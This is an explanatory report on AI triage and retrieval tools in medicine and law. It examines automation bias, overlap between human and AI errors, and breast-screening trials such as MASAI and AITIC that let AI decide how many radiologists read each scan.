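# AI tools that sort and retrieve cases for doctors and lawyers, with a human making the decision

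## What these tools do and what the human check is for

Doctors and lawyers increasingly work with artificial intelligence (AI) tools that sort cases or find material for them. In a hospital, the software may move a suspicious scan to the top of a radiologist's list or answer a doctor's question using published trials. In a law firm, it may rank a million emails by likely relevance or find earlier judgments on a point of law. The professional still makes the diagnosis or signs the brief. People in the field call this a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must act on, approve or be able to change an AI output before it takes effect.

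The human check is meant to catch the machine's mistakes and to keep a person answerable for the decision. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) treats the second purpose as an ethical commitment in its own right, with the clinician holding both the authority to decide and the responsibility for the result. A doctor who signs every AI report unread is still answerable for all of them but catches no mistakes. The paper also warns that people who rely on a tool for long enough may lose the skill to notice when it fails.

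### Triage tools and retrieval tools

A triage tool sorts cases by urgency or risk, so that some get attention first, get more attention, or get none. For radiology, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines triage software more narrowly in its *Product Classification*. The software is allowed to flag an urgent image or move it up the list, but not to give the radiologist any other information from its analysis.

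BriefCase, made by Aidoc, looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, on chest CT scans and moves suspected cases up the reading queue. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,252 scans from before and after one academic hospital installed it. For patients with a clot, the average wait between scan and first report fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes during working hours. On nights, weekends and holidays it went from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that chance could easily explain. Radiologists read every scan in both periods. The software changed only the order in which they read them, which matters little when the queue is short.

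The legal counterpart is document review. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents it holds, which can mean searching through millions. Lawyers label a sample as relevant or irrelevant, software learns from the labels and ranks the rest by likely relevance, and the lawyers read from the top down. At some point they stop, and nobody opens the documents ranked lower.

Retrieval tools find material in a collection, and most recent ones also summarise it. A doctor might ask whether a drug is safe for a patient with kidney disease and get back a paragraph with links to trials and guidelines. A lawyer might ask when a court will enforce a non-compete clause and get an answer that cites statutes and cases.

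Most of these products combine a search engine with a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The developer cuts the document collection into passages and usually converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the system converts it in the same way, picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and gives them to the LLM along with the question. The LLM then writes an answer from those passages, normally with a reference to each. The references let the user check the answer against real documents, whereas an LLM working from its training alone may cite documents that do not exist. The search may still miss the leading case or return one that a higher court has since overruled,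 and the LLM may misstate a passage or add something that no passage contains.

Checking a tool that sorts cases adds less work than checking one that retrieves them. A radiologist who opens a flagged scan does the reading that the job already required, so the check adds no work. A lawyer must read each cited case to verify a summary, which takes up some of the time the tool saved. Reading the cited cases also does not reveal relevant cases that the search missed.

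### Where the human stands

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual vocabulary. A person *in* the loop approves each decision, a person *on* the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. These labels leave out something that matters a good deal to doctors and lawyers, namely whether the professional forms a view before or after seeing the machine's. Four positions cover most of the arrangements in use:

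- The professional decides first, writes the decision down, then sees the AI's view and may revise.
- The AI's output comes first, and the professional approves, edits or rejects each one.
- The professional reviews only the cases that the AI flags.
- The AI's outputs take effect, and someone audits a sample afterwards.

Someone who audits a sample of outputs afterwards is not strictly in the loop for any single case, because the output has already taken effect. Large organisations tend to combine different kinds of human check. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a set-up in which an operator monitors individual outputs, a domain expert reviews borderline cases and developers study the system's behaviour over time.

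One randomised trial has directly tested whether physicians do better consulting an AI before or after giving their own answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases each. Physicians who used only conventional resources scored 75% on a diagnostic rubric. Those who answered first and then consulted a customised version of the LLM GPT-4 finished at 82%, and those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. The AI alone averaged 87%. The three-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score closest to what happens to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

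So the trial does not support the idea that deciding first produces better answers. The argument for deciding first depends on the physician and the model reaching their answers independently, and in the trial they often did not. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case on its own before considering those answers, but it often failed to do so. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the model's own list 48% of the time, against 3% when the model had not seen them. A physician who got that list back would have read it as confirmation. The obvious fix is to send the model the case without the physician's answers, and to compare the two sets of answers only once both exist.

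### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, including when it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes between overlooking problems that a system fails to flag and acting on its incorrect advice. The report also describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistaken suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A professional with a long queue has a similar reason to leave mistakes uncorrected.

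The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. No AI produced the suggestions, and a clinic would probably not keep using a tool that was wrong on three images in ten, so these figures do not carry over to practice. But these were radiologists reading mammograms, and even the very experienced ones were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. Training does not seem to remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning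 Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors lowered the scores of doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI.

Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the positive results came from online workers judging matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a stranger would reoffend. All four negative studies used experts on tasks that fit their own work, and when experts doing their real tasks did show the bias, it was much weaker. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in working clinics, used a classifier to check physicians' notes for traces of AI text. The classifier could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who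 did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the result would have been the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot.

Short experiments may also miss how a user's reliance on a tool changes over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that a user may grow more trusting, tire of alerts and ignore them, or gradually learn when the tool is reliable. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with such changes in any way.

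*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) uses a strict measure of the bias, taken from earlier research. It counts the cases in which a person had the right answer and gave it up for the system's wrong one. This requires a record of the person's initial answer, which a workplace gets as a by-product when professionals decide first but cannot get when they only approve drafts.

### The errors that remain

A human check removes some errors and adds others. If the human has the last word, then

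errors that remain = AI errors the human fails to catch + correct AI outputs the human wrongly overturns.

Suppose an AI tool gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of those errors but also overturns 10 correct outputs. That leaves 30 errors, 20 from the AI and 10 from the reviewer, so the check has cut errors by 40%.

If the same 1,000 cases go to a reviewer who shares the AI's blind spots, that reviewer might catch only 10 of the 50 errors and also overturn 10 correct outputs. That leaves 40 of the AI's errors and adds 10 new ones, for a total of 50, the same as with no reviewer. The hospital or firm has paid for 1,000 reviews without reducing the number of errors, though some of them now affect different people.

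Review helps only when the reviewer catches more errors than they introduce, which gets harder as the AI improves. The better reviewer described earlier catches 60% of AI errors and overturns about 1% of correct outputs. If a new version of the AI is wrong on only 10 cases in 1,000, this reviewer catches 6 of those errors but overturns about 10 of the 990 correct outputs. That leaves roughly 14 errors, compared with 10 from the AI alone. With this reviewer, review reduces errors only when the AI's error rate is above about 1.7%. As the tool becomes more accurate, the reviewer needs to overturn its output less often and on better grounds.

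In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), paid online raters and AI models answered the same 3,957 questions, on tasks such as fact-checking and spotting unsafe plans. One model, Anthropic's Sonnet, was wrong on 34.7% of them. On 12.7% of all questions, the model was wrong and a panel of three unaided raters was right. On 15.5%, the model was right and the panel was wrong. Always letting the panel decide would leave 34.7 − 12.7 + 15.5 = 37.5% wrong, slightly worse than the model alone. Someone who always knew whether to believe the model or the panel would be wrong on only 22.0%. The raters were not doctors or lawyers, but the gap between 37.5% and 22.0% gives an idea of how much depends on knowing when to overrule the model.

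The sum also depends on people agreeing about what counts as an error, and sometimes they do not. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten annotators judged the same 50 suspected errors in clinical decisions by AI systems. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.28 on whether each decision contained an error and 0.16 on whether it carried moderate or severe potential harm. A difference of a few errors between two arrangements may therefore be due only to who did the grading.

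### Error overlap

The two reviewers in the example overturned the same number of correct outputs and differed only in how often they failed on the cases where the AI failed. *Error overlap* is the degree to which the human and the AI fail on the same cases. Accuracy figures don't measure it, because two tools can both be 90% accurate even if one fails on the cases doctors get wrong and the other gets those cases right.

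Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, a paper from October 2026, propose that hospitals measure the overlap before they adopt an LLM. Clinicians first record a diagnosis and plan without help. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores both against a reference standard agreed in advance. Each case then falls into one of four cells. The paper's worked example, for an imagined audit of 1,000 cases, comes out like this:

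| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9.5% × 7.5%, or 0.71%, of cases. The audit found that both were wrong on 1.5%, about twice that, so the hospital cannot count on either to catch the other's mistakes. The paper suggests that a hospital might refuse a tool when shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors, and should set a tighter limit for cases where an error could do serious harm.

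There are good reasons to expect human and AI errors to overlap somewhat. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had explained the year before that even differently designed systems fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder. Ambiguous patients are hard for both doctors and models, and an LLM trained on medical text may pick up the habits of thought that mislead the doctors who wrote it. Even so, a person tends to be a better second reader than another model. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between human and AI errors, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two AI models.

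Automation bias then adds to any initial overlap in errors. In that study, raters with AI help were right on 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for unaided raters. The aided raters did better on the questions Sonnet got right, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers did not design the comparison to prove cause, but the pattern is consistent with people adopting the model's mistakes along with its correct answers. Amoei and colleagues therefore want clinicians to judge each case before the model does or in parallel with it, and want hospitals to repeat the audit once clinicians are using the tool. When doctor and model disagree, the case should go to a second doctor who has seen neither answer.

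The proposal's weak point is that it needs so much data. With 1,000 cases and independent errors, a hospital would expect about seven shared errors, too few to tell a safe overlap from an unsafe one. By the paper's calculation, a clinician and model with independent errors would pass the test in only 3% of audits that size, and in 60% of audits with 20,000 cases. Few hospitals can have experts adjudicate 20,000 cases, let alone do it again after every software update. The researchers know of no published audit of this kind from a hospital's own cases, and the idea may be more useful to large health systems that pool their data than to the single sites it is meant for.

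### Rare cases, and cases nobody reads

So far the human has looked at every case. Triage saves reading time only when people stop doing that, and how much it saves depends on how common the true cases are. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a tool finds, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, give the share of cases that a tool flags as

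prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity).

For an illustrative tool with sensitivity and specificity of 90%, used on 1,000 cases, that gives:

| True cases | Flagged for a human | Left unread | True cases among the unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 108 | 892 | 1 |
| 100 | 180 | 820 | 10 |
| 300 | 340 | 660 | 30 |

When 10 cases in 1,000 are real, reviewers can skip 89% of the reading but miss one real case. When 300 are real, they skip less and miss 30. Even a perfect tool must send every real case to a reviewer, so the share of reading it saves can't exceed the share of cases that aren't real. But when only 10 in 1,000 are real, just 9 of the 108 flagged cases are real, and a reviewer who has seen eleven false alarms for every real case may start to dismiss the flags.

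None of this applies to tools like BriefCase that only reorder a queue. For these tools, the FDA researchers found that prevalence made little difference to the time saved in a busy clinic, while workload made a very large difference. In their model, with a single radiologist who needs ten minutes per image, triage saves about 2 minutes per diseased patient in a quiet clinic and about an hour in a busy one. Reordering the queue may delay other patients, and *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) describes this risk for people whose condition none of the installed tools is designed to detect.

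When a tool removes cases from the queue, the human reviewer cannot catch its errors in those cases. Suppose that 20 of the AI's 50 errors are in cases it has sorted into the unread pile. Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake leaves those 20. DERM, a skin-lesion tool evaluated by NICE, the body that assesses medical technology for England's health service, can run with or without a human second reading. When it labels a lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* puts the share of cases that could leave this way at around 30%. If DERM runs without the second reading and labels a melanoma benign, dermatologists later in the pathway cannot catch the error at this stage, however skilled they are.

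Researchers counted such cases in a breast-screening trial. According to cancer.fr, they put the scans of 31,301 women through both ordinary double reading and a strategy in which no radiologist read the scans that the AI ranked as low risk. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI strategy found more cancers overall, but that 11 of the cancers it missed were in scans it had ranked as low risk. The researchers could count those 11 only because other radiologists were reading every scan in parallel. In routine use, without that parallel reading, no one would have known about them until the women developed symptoms or came back for another screening.

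The usual way to catch errors the AI misses is to give some unflagged cases an ordinary review as well. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for food-aid payments in the United States. The AI could not detect some types of error. Even when it flagged every error of the other types, checking flagged cases alone brought 21 jurisdictions to the target, and adding ordinary review raised the number to 27.

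A small audit sample is unlikely to catch misses when they are rare. In the top row of the table, one true case sits among 892 unread ones. An auditor who draws 100 of them at random has an 11% chance of finding it. If the auditor finds nothing, the result is still compatible with about two dozen missed cases, at the usual 95% confidence. Drawing 500 and finding nothing would lower that to about three, but the auditor would have to do more than half the reading that the tool had saved.

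## Breast cancer screening: AI decides how many radiologists read each scan

Breast screening programmes regularly invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is called double reading. If either suspects cancer, the scan usually goes to a consensus meeting, where two or more radiologists decide together whether to call the woman back for further tests.

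Double reading takes a lot of extra work to find a few more cancers. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading detected 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more cancer for nearly 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and more than 99% of the scans they read show no cancer. A tool that could identify which scans need a second reader, or any reader at all, would free much of their time.

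Two readers still miss some cancers. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed between a clear mammogram and the next scheduled one. Some of these tumours grow after the scan, but in 20–30% of cases radiologists who re-examine the earlier mammogram find highly suspicious signs. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, so people running a programme that cuts readings need to know whether interval cancers become more common as a result.

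### The MASAI trial

The largest randomised test so far is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

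The radiologists could see the score before they started reading. On scans scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologist looked at the marks only after reading the scan without them. For the 1% of scans with the highest risk, radiologists were told to call the woman back unless the alarm was obviously false.

Lång and colleagues wanted the AI's score to influence the radiologist, which many designs try to prevent. A radiologist who knows that cancer is very rare in scans with low scores should call back fewer healthy women from that group, and one who knows that a score of 10 often means cancer should examine those scans more carefully. Amoei and colleagues, who want clinicians to judge each case before or in parallel with the model, would object that the human is then no longer an independent check. In MASAI, for example, the first reader of a scan scored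 2 already knew that the software had rated it low risk.

The workload saving follows almost entirely from how many scans go to each path. If a share *s* of the scans goes to one reader and the rest go to two, the number of readings falls by *s*/2. With a radiologist on every scan, the saving can therefore never exceed 50%. Lång and colleagues published the breakdown for the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

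| AI score | Scans | Radiologists per scan | Readings | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 5,750 | 208 |
| No score | 306 | 2 | 612 | 0 |
| Total | 39,996 | | 43,177 | 244 |

Reading all of these scans twice would have taken 79,992 readings, so the saving was 46%. The researchers reported 44.3% because they also counted readings at consensus meetings, which added about 3,200 in each group and which the AI did not reduce. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that over the whole trial, radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group (61,248) than in the other group (109,692).

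These are counts of readings, which nobody timed. Scans that score 10 probably take longer to read than the rest, so the saving in hours may be smaller than the saving in readings. Lång and colleagues estimate that, for the first 80,000 women, one radiologist reading 50 scans an hour would have needed 4.6 months less for the AI group's readings than for the other group's.

The radiologists did not simply follow the score. They were told to call back all women in the highest-risk 1% except obvious false alarms, but they called back only 189 of 490, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. In both groups, 1.5% of all the women screened were called back and turned out not to have cancer. Lång and colleagues took this as a sign that the AI had not introduced harmful automation bias. But false alarms can only reveal too much trust in high scores. A radiologist who trusted a low score too much would miss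 a cancer, which would show up later as an interval cancer.

### What the final results established

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, Lancet, January 2026) reports the two-year follow-up. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 with double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

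MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, designed to test whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. This design makes sense when the new method has some other advantage, which here was saving time. The researchers had set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20. The confidence interval, the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, had an upper end of 1.18, so the trial narrowly showed non-inferiority.

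The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more, a range that includes no difference. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of 11. With counts of this size, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 13 (the square root of 82 + 93).

Much of the coverage nevertheless presented the 12% reduction in interval cancers as an effect of the AI. Lund University announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" in *AI support in breast cancer screening* and gave both counts, which is accurate for the women in the trial. Burge (2026), in *AI-supported breast screening improves cancer detection rate*, told Australian family doctors that women who had an AI-assisted mammogram were 12% less likely to get a breast cancer diagnosis in the following years. The radiologist quoted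 in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called the reduction clinically relevant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, by an expert panel, correctly describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

The better evidence of improvement is the rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, with specificity at 98.5% in both groups. Chance would produce a gap in sensitivity that large only about 3% of the time. It helps to see where the two percentages come from. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

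- AI group: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- Double reading: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

The two groups were formed at random and were almost equal in size, so they should have contained about the same number of women with cancer. Yet doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the extra 65 may be due to chance. The rest are either cancers that would have surfaced later, which screening is meant to catch early, or cancers that would never have caused trouble. Diagnosing the second kind is called overdiagnosis. It leads to unnecessary treatment but still raises the programme's sensitivity.

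Hernström and colleagues give some reason to favour the first explanation. Invasive cancers rose from 217 to 270, mostly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, known as *in situ*, rose from 45 to 68, but about half of that increase was in the high-grade form and none was in the lowest grade, which is the least likely to progress. The next screening rounds should help settle the question, because if the AI found cancers early, fewer should turn up in those women later.

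MASAI also did not separate the effects of risk scores, marked areas and fewer readers, because the AI group had all three. All the scans came from one make of mammography machine and were read at one centre, where only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. A programme with less experienced staff could get a different result.

### Leaving low-risk scans unread: the AITIC trial

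Radiologists in MASAI made 30,464 readings of scans that scored 1 to 7 and found six cancers, about one per 5,000 scans. AITIC, the trial of unread scans described earlier, tested skipping such readings in Córdoba, Spain, with the same version of Transpara. The trial paper, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, appeared in Nature Medicine in March 2026.

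Both strategies were applied to the scans of all 31,301 women. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists independently read each scan without AI. Under the AI strategy, according to the trial's registry entry in BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, no radiologist read scans that the AI scored below 8, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Each unread scan saves two readings, so the share of readings saved equals the share of scans left unread and can exceed 50%. In this trial, the AI strategy saved 63.6% of readings.

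Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, an increase of 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). The call-back rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, an increase of 14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%), and failed its non-inferiority test. Allegretto wrongly reported in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the rate had passed. In this trial, the AI strategy would have found about 30 more cancers and called back roughly 220 more women. The share of called-back women who had cancer stayed at about 13%.

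Both increases came from ordinary mammograms. Almost half of the women had digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast. In that group, neither rate changed much, and the workload fell by 65.5%. Radiologists reading ordinary mammograms may have become more willing to call women back because every scan they read had already scored high, though the trial was not designed to test this.

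Extra call-backs use up some of the saved time. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, assume one minute per reading in Norway's programme and an hour of a radiologist's time per call-back. By those figures, the AITIC strategy would save about 660 hours of reading, but additional call-backs would take up 220 of them. Reading screening mammograms accounts for only about 9% of the work of radiologists at Norwegian breast centres, so halving it would free less than 5% of their time. Hovda and colleagues suggest that AI's main benefit may be finding more cancers.

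AITIC's *paired* design, in which each woman serves as her own comparison, has two advantages over MASAI's. It removes chance differences between groups of women, so AITIC could establish a 15% rise in detection with less than a third of MASAI's participants. It also has radiologists read the roughly 19,900 scans that the AI strategy leaves unread, where they found the 11 cancers that OncoDaily reported, or about one in every 1,800 scans.

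ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it. These cannot both be totals, because the AI strategy would then have found 43 more cancers, and the published detection rates put the difference at about 30. The most likely explanation is that the 11 are only the cancers in scans that no radiologist read, and that radiologists working with the AI missed about 13 more in scans they did read. The AI strategy would then have missed about 24 cancers in total, still far fewer than 54.

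The company adds that 91% of the cancers the AI strategy missed had been spotted by only one of the two standard readers. If this refers to the 11 cancers, ten of them were also missed by an experienced radiologist. A single reader of those scans, as in MASAI, would be expected to catch about six of the 11. This might partly explain why the rate of cancers found among low-scoring scans was lower in Sweden, although the women and the machines also differed.

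The paired design cannot show how women would fare if a programme actually left their scans unread. The standard readers caught those 11 cancers and the women went on to further tests, so nobody can count them as interval cancers. If the AI and both standard readers missed a cancer, it does not appear in the comparison. Measuring the effect on interval cancers would require a randomised trial like MASAI in which one group's low-risk scans went unread.

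### Other places to put the AI

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, pools the detection results of three prospective studies but advises against using the pooled figure because the studies addressed different questions. Germany's PRAIM study and the UK's GEMINI study, for example, addressed different questions, though in both the AI can flag a scan after radiologists have cleared it.

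*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites. Two radiologists still read every scan. A program called Vara tagged 57% of the scans as normal in the radiologists' worklist. If a radiologist marked a scan as clear that Vara had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert outlined the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the decision or keep it.

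In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. This led to 541 call-backs and 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in scans that the software had tagged as normal, so they can catch the software's mistakes if they read those scans.

The "normal" tag may have made radiologists less likely to find cancers in the scans that carried it. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers in about 155,000 tagged scans, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, where radiologists did not submit their reports through the AI viewer, they found 25 in about 107,000 scans that the software had also rated normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. The numbers are small and the groups were not random, so this is only a hint of automation bias. Eisemann and colleagues note that labelling scans as normal may exploit this bias to reduce unnecessary call-backs.

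The study's main weakness is that scans were not randomly assigned to groups. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each scan, and could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read all the tagged scans in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the harder scans, which left more cancers in the control group. The researchers had to replace their original analysis with a statistical method that gives the most weight to scans about equally likely to end up in either group.

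The adjustment widened the difference in detection rates and reversed the difference in call-backs. Detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without before adjustment, and 6.7 and 5.7 after it, an increase of 17.6% with AI. Call-backs were 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without before adjustment, and 37.4 and 38.3 after it. The researchers ran several checks, including one with a sham intervention that correctly showed almost no effect, and the adjusted figures may well be right. But they depend on the researchers having identified what drove the radiologists' choices, which was unnecessary in MASAI because it was randomised. Some of the researchers also work for the company that makes Vara, and the study has no interval cancer results yet.

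Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Readings would have fallen by 56.7%, detection would have stayed 16.7% above the control group, and call-backs would have fallen by 15%. In AITIC, the Córdoba study, radiologists read only the scans that remained, and call-backs rose by about 15%. Eisemann and colleagues had removed the call-backs from unread scans and assumed that radiologists would read the others as before. The products and programmes differ, so AITIC does not prove that assumption wrong, but it is a reason to be careful with simulated savings.

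*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the GEMINI study at one screening service in Aberdeen. A program called Mia checked the scans of 10,889 women, and its results stayed hidden until double reading was over. When Mia recommended a call-back and the radiologists had not, other readers reviewed the scan. This happened 1,345 times and led to 55 call-backs and 11 cancers beyond the 106 found by routine reading. In four of the 11, human arbiters had already discussed the scan and cleared it.

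Used this way, the AI adds work, with 6% more readings and 11.3% more call-backs. The researchers also simulated a way to save work, in which Mia replaces the second radiologist whenever it agrees with the first that a scan is clear. Combined with the extra check, this would have kept the 10.4% gain in cancers detected and cut readings by up to 31%, with almost no change in call-backs. One radiologist would still have read every scan without seeing the AI's result. The saving is smaller than in MASAI or AITIC, and the simulation has the same weakness as the German one. An IT error also kept the scans of almost 5,000 women from reaching the AI, and the software could not read about a tenth of the scans it received.

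### Who answers for a scan that nobody read

In MASAI, a radiologist read every scan and made the final decision on whether to call the woman back. Lång and colleagues consider this a practical way to meet existing medical and legal requirements. If a cancer turns up later, other radiologists can examine the old scan and judge whether a competent reader should have seen it.

In the AITIC strategy, almost two-thirds of the scans have no human reader. The human decision was to buy the product and leave scans that score below 8 unread. The hospital or screening programme that sets this rule is most plausibly responsible for the cancers the rule misses, since it chose how many to accept. ScreenPoint Medical says its product is cleared as an aid for physicians, and that reading without a physician falls outside both its US clearance and its European certificate. A hospital that used the product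 that way would probably find it hard to shift the blame to the manufacturer. The AITIC researchers have called for studies of the legal issues. Hovda and colleagues think the EU's AI Act requires human oversight here, but add that a definition of "overseen" might one day allow reading without a physician for low-risk scans.

Whoever sets the rule can at least work out beforehand what it is likely to cost. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, ran an open-source risk model called Mirai on 114,229 past mammograms from one American centre and compared two thresholds for leaving scans unread:

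| Scans left unread if the risk score is at most | Share unread | Cancers among them | Of these, caught by radiologists at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 30 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 |

The last column is the fairest measure of harm because it counts only cancers that radiologists had caught; they had missed the others too. Raising the threshold from the lower value to the higher one means radiologists read 44,000 fewer scans, but 111 more of the cancers they had caught are missed, about one for every 400 scans.

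Bernstein and colleagues point out that radiologists with fewer scans to read might find more of the cancers in them. If they caught 30% of the cancers they used to miss, the lower threshold would cause no additional misses overall. The 30% is an illustration, and nobody has measured it. Even if the totals balanced, some women would benefit while other women's cancers went unread, and a hospital would still owe the second group an explanation of why it chose that threshold.

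### How a programme could notice a drifting threshold

The share of scans that fall at or below a fixed threshold of 7 can vary. ScreenPoint calibrated Transpara so that each score would cover about a tenth of scans, which should put 70% at 7 or below. The share was 76% in MASAI and about 62% for ordinary mammograms in Córdoba, which used the same version of the software. A new machine, an update to its image processing or a change in the women who attend could also shift the scores.

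This problem arose in GEMINI, where Mia recommended calling back 14.6% of women at the chosen setting, compared with 13.0% in older data from the same centre. De Vries and colleagues suspect that either natural variation or a software update on the mammography machines caused the difference. The manufacturer had advised recalibrating the AI before the study began, but the team had neither the time nor the approvals to do it. They postponed further changes to the machines until the study ended, which an ordinary screening service cannot do indefinitely.

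The quickest warning sign is a change in the share of scans at each score. A centre that screens 1,000 women a week could expect this share to vary by chance by about three percentage points either way from week to week, so a lasting shift of six points would be visible within a couple of weeks. Tracking the share requires no cancer diagnoses and costs almost nothing. It can show that something has changed, but not whether the software is missing cancers.

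A centre can then try to find the cause. If it runs a fixed set of old scans with known outcomes through every new version of the AI, it will see what each update has changed. The MASAI researchers are keeping their mammograms for this purpose. Old scans can't show the effect of a change to the mammography machine, because they were taken before it. To test for that, de Vries and colleagues suggest imaging realistic artificial breasts.

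Radiologists could check for missed cancers by reading a random sample of the unread scans, as lawyers do with documents that their software has ranked as irrelevant. But if the normal rate is one missed cancer per 1,800 unread scans, a programme would have to read roughly 18,000 of them, nearly as many as there were in AITIC, to have a good chance of noticing that the rate had doubled.

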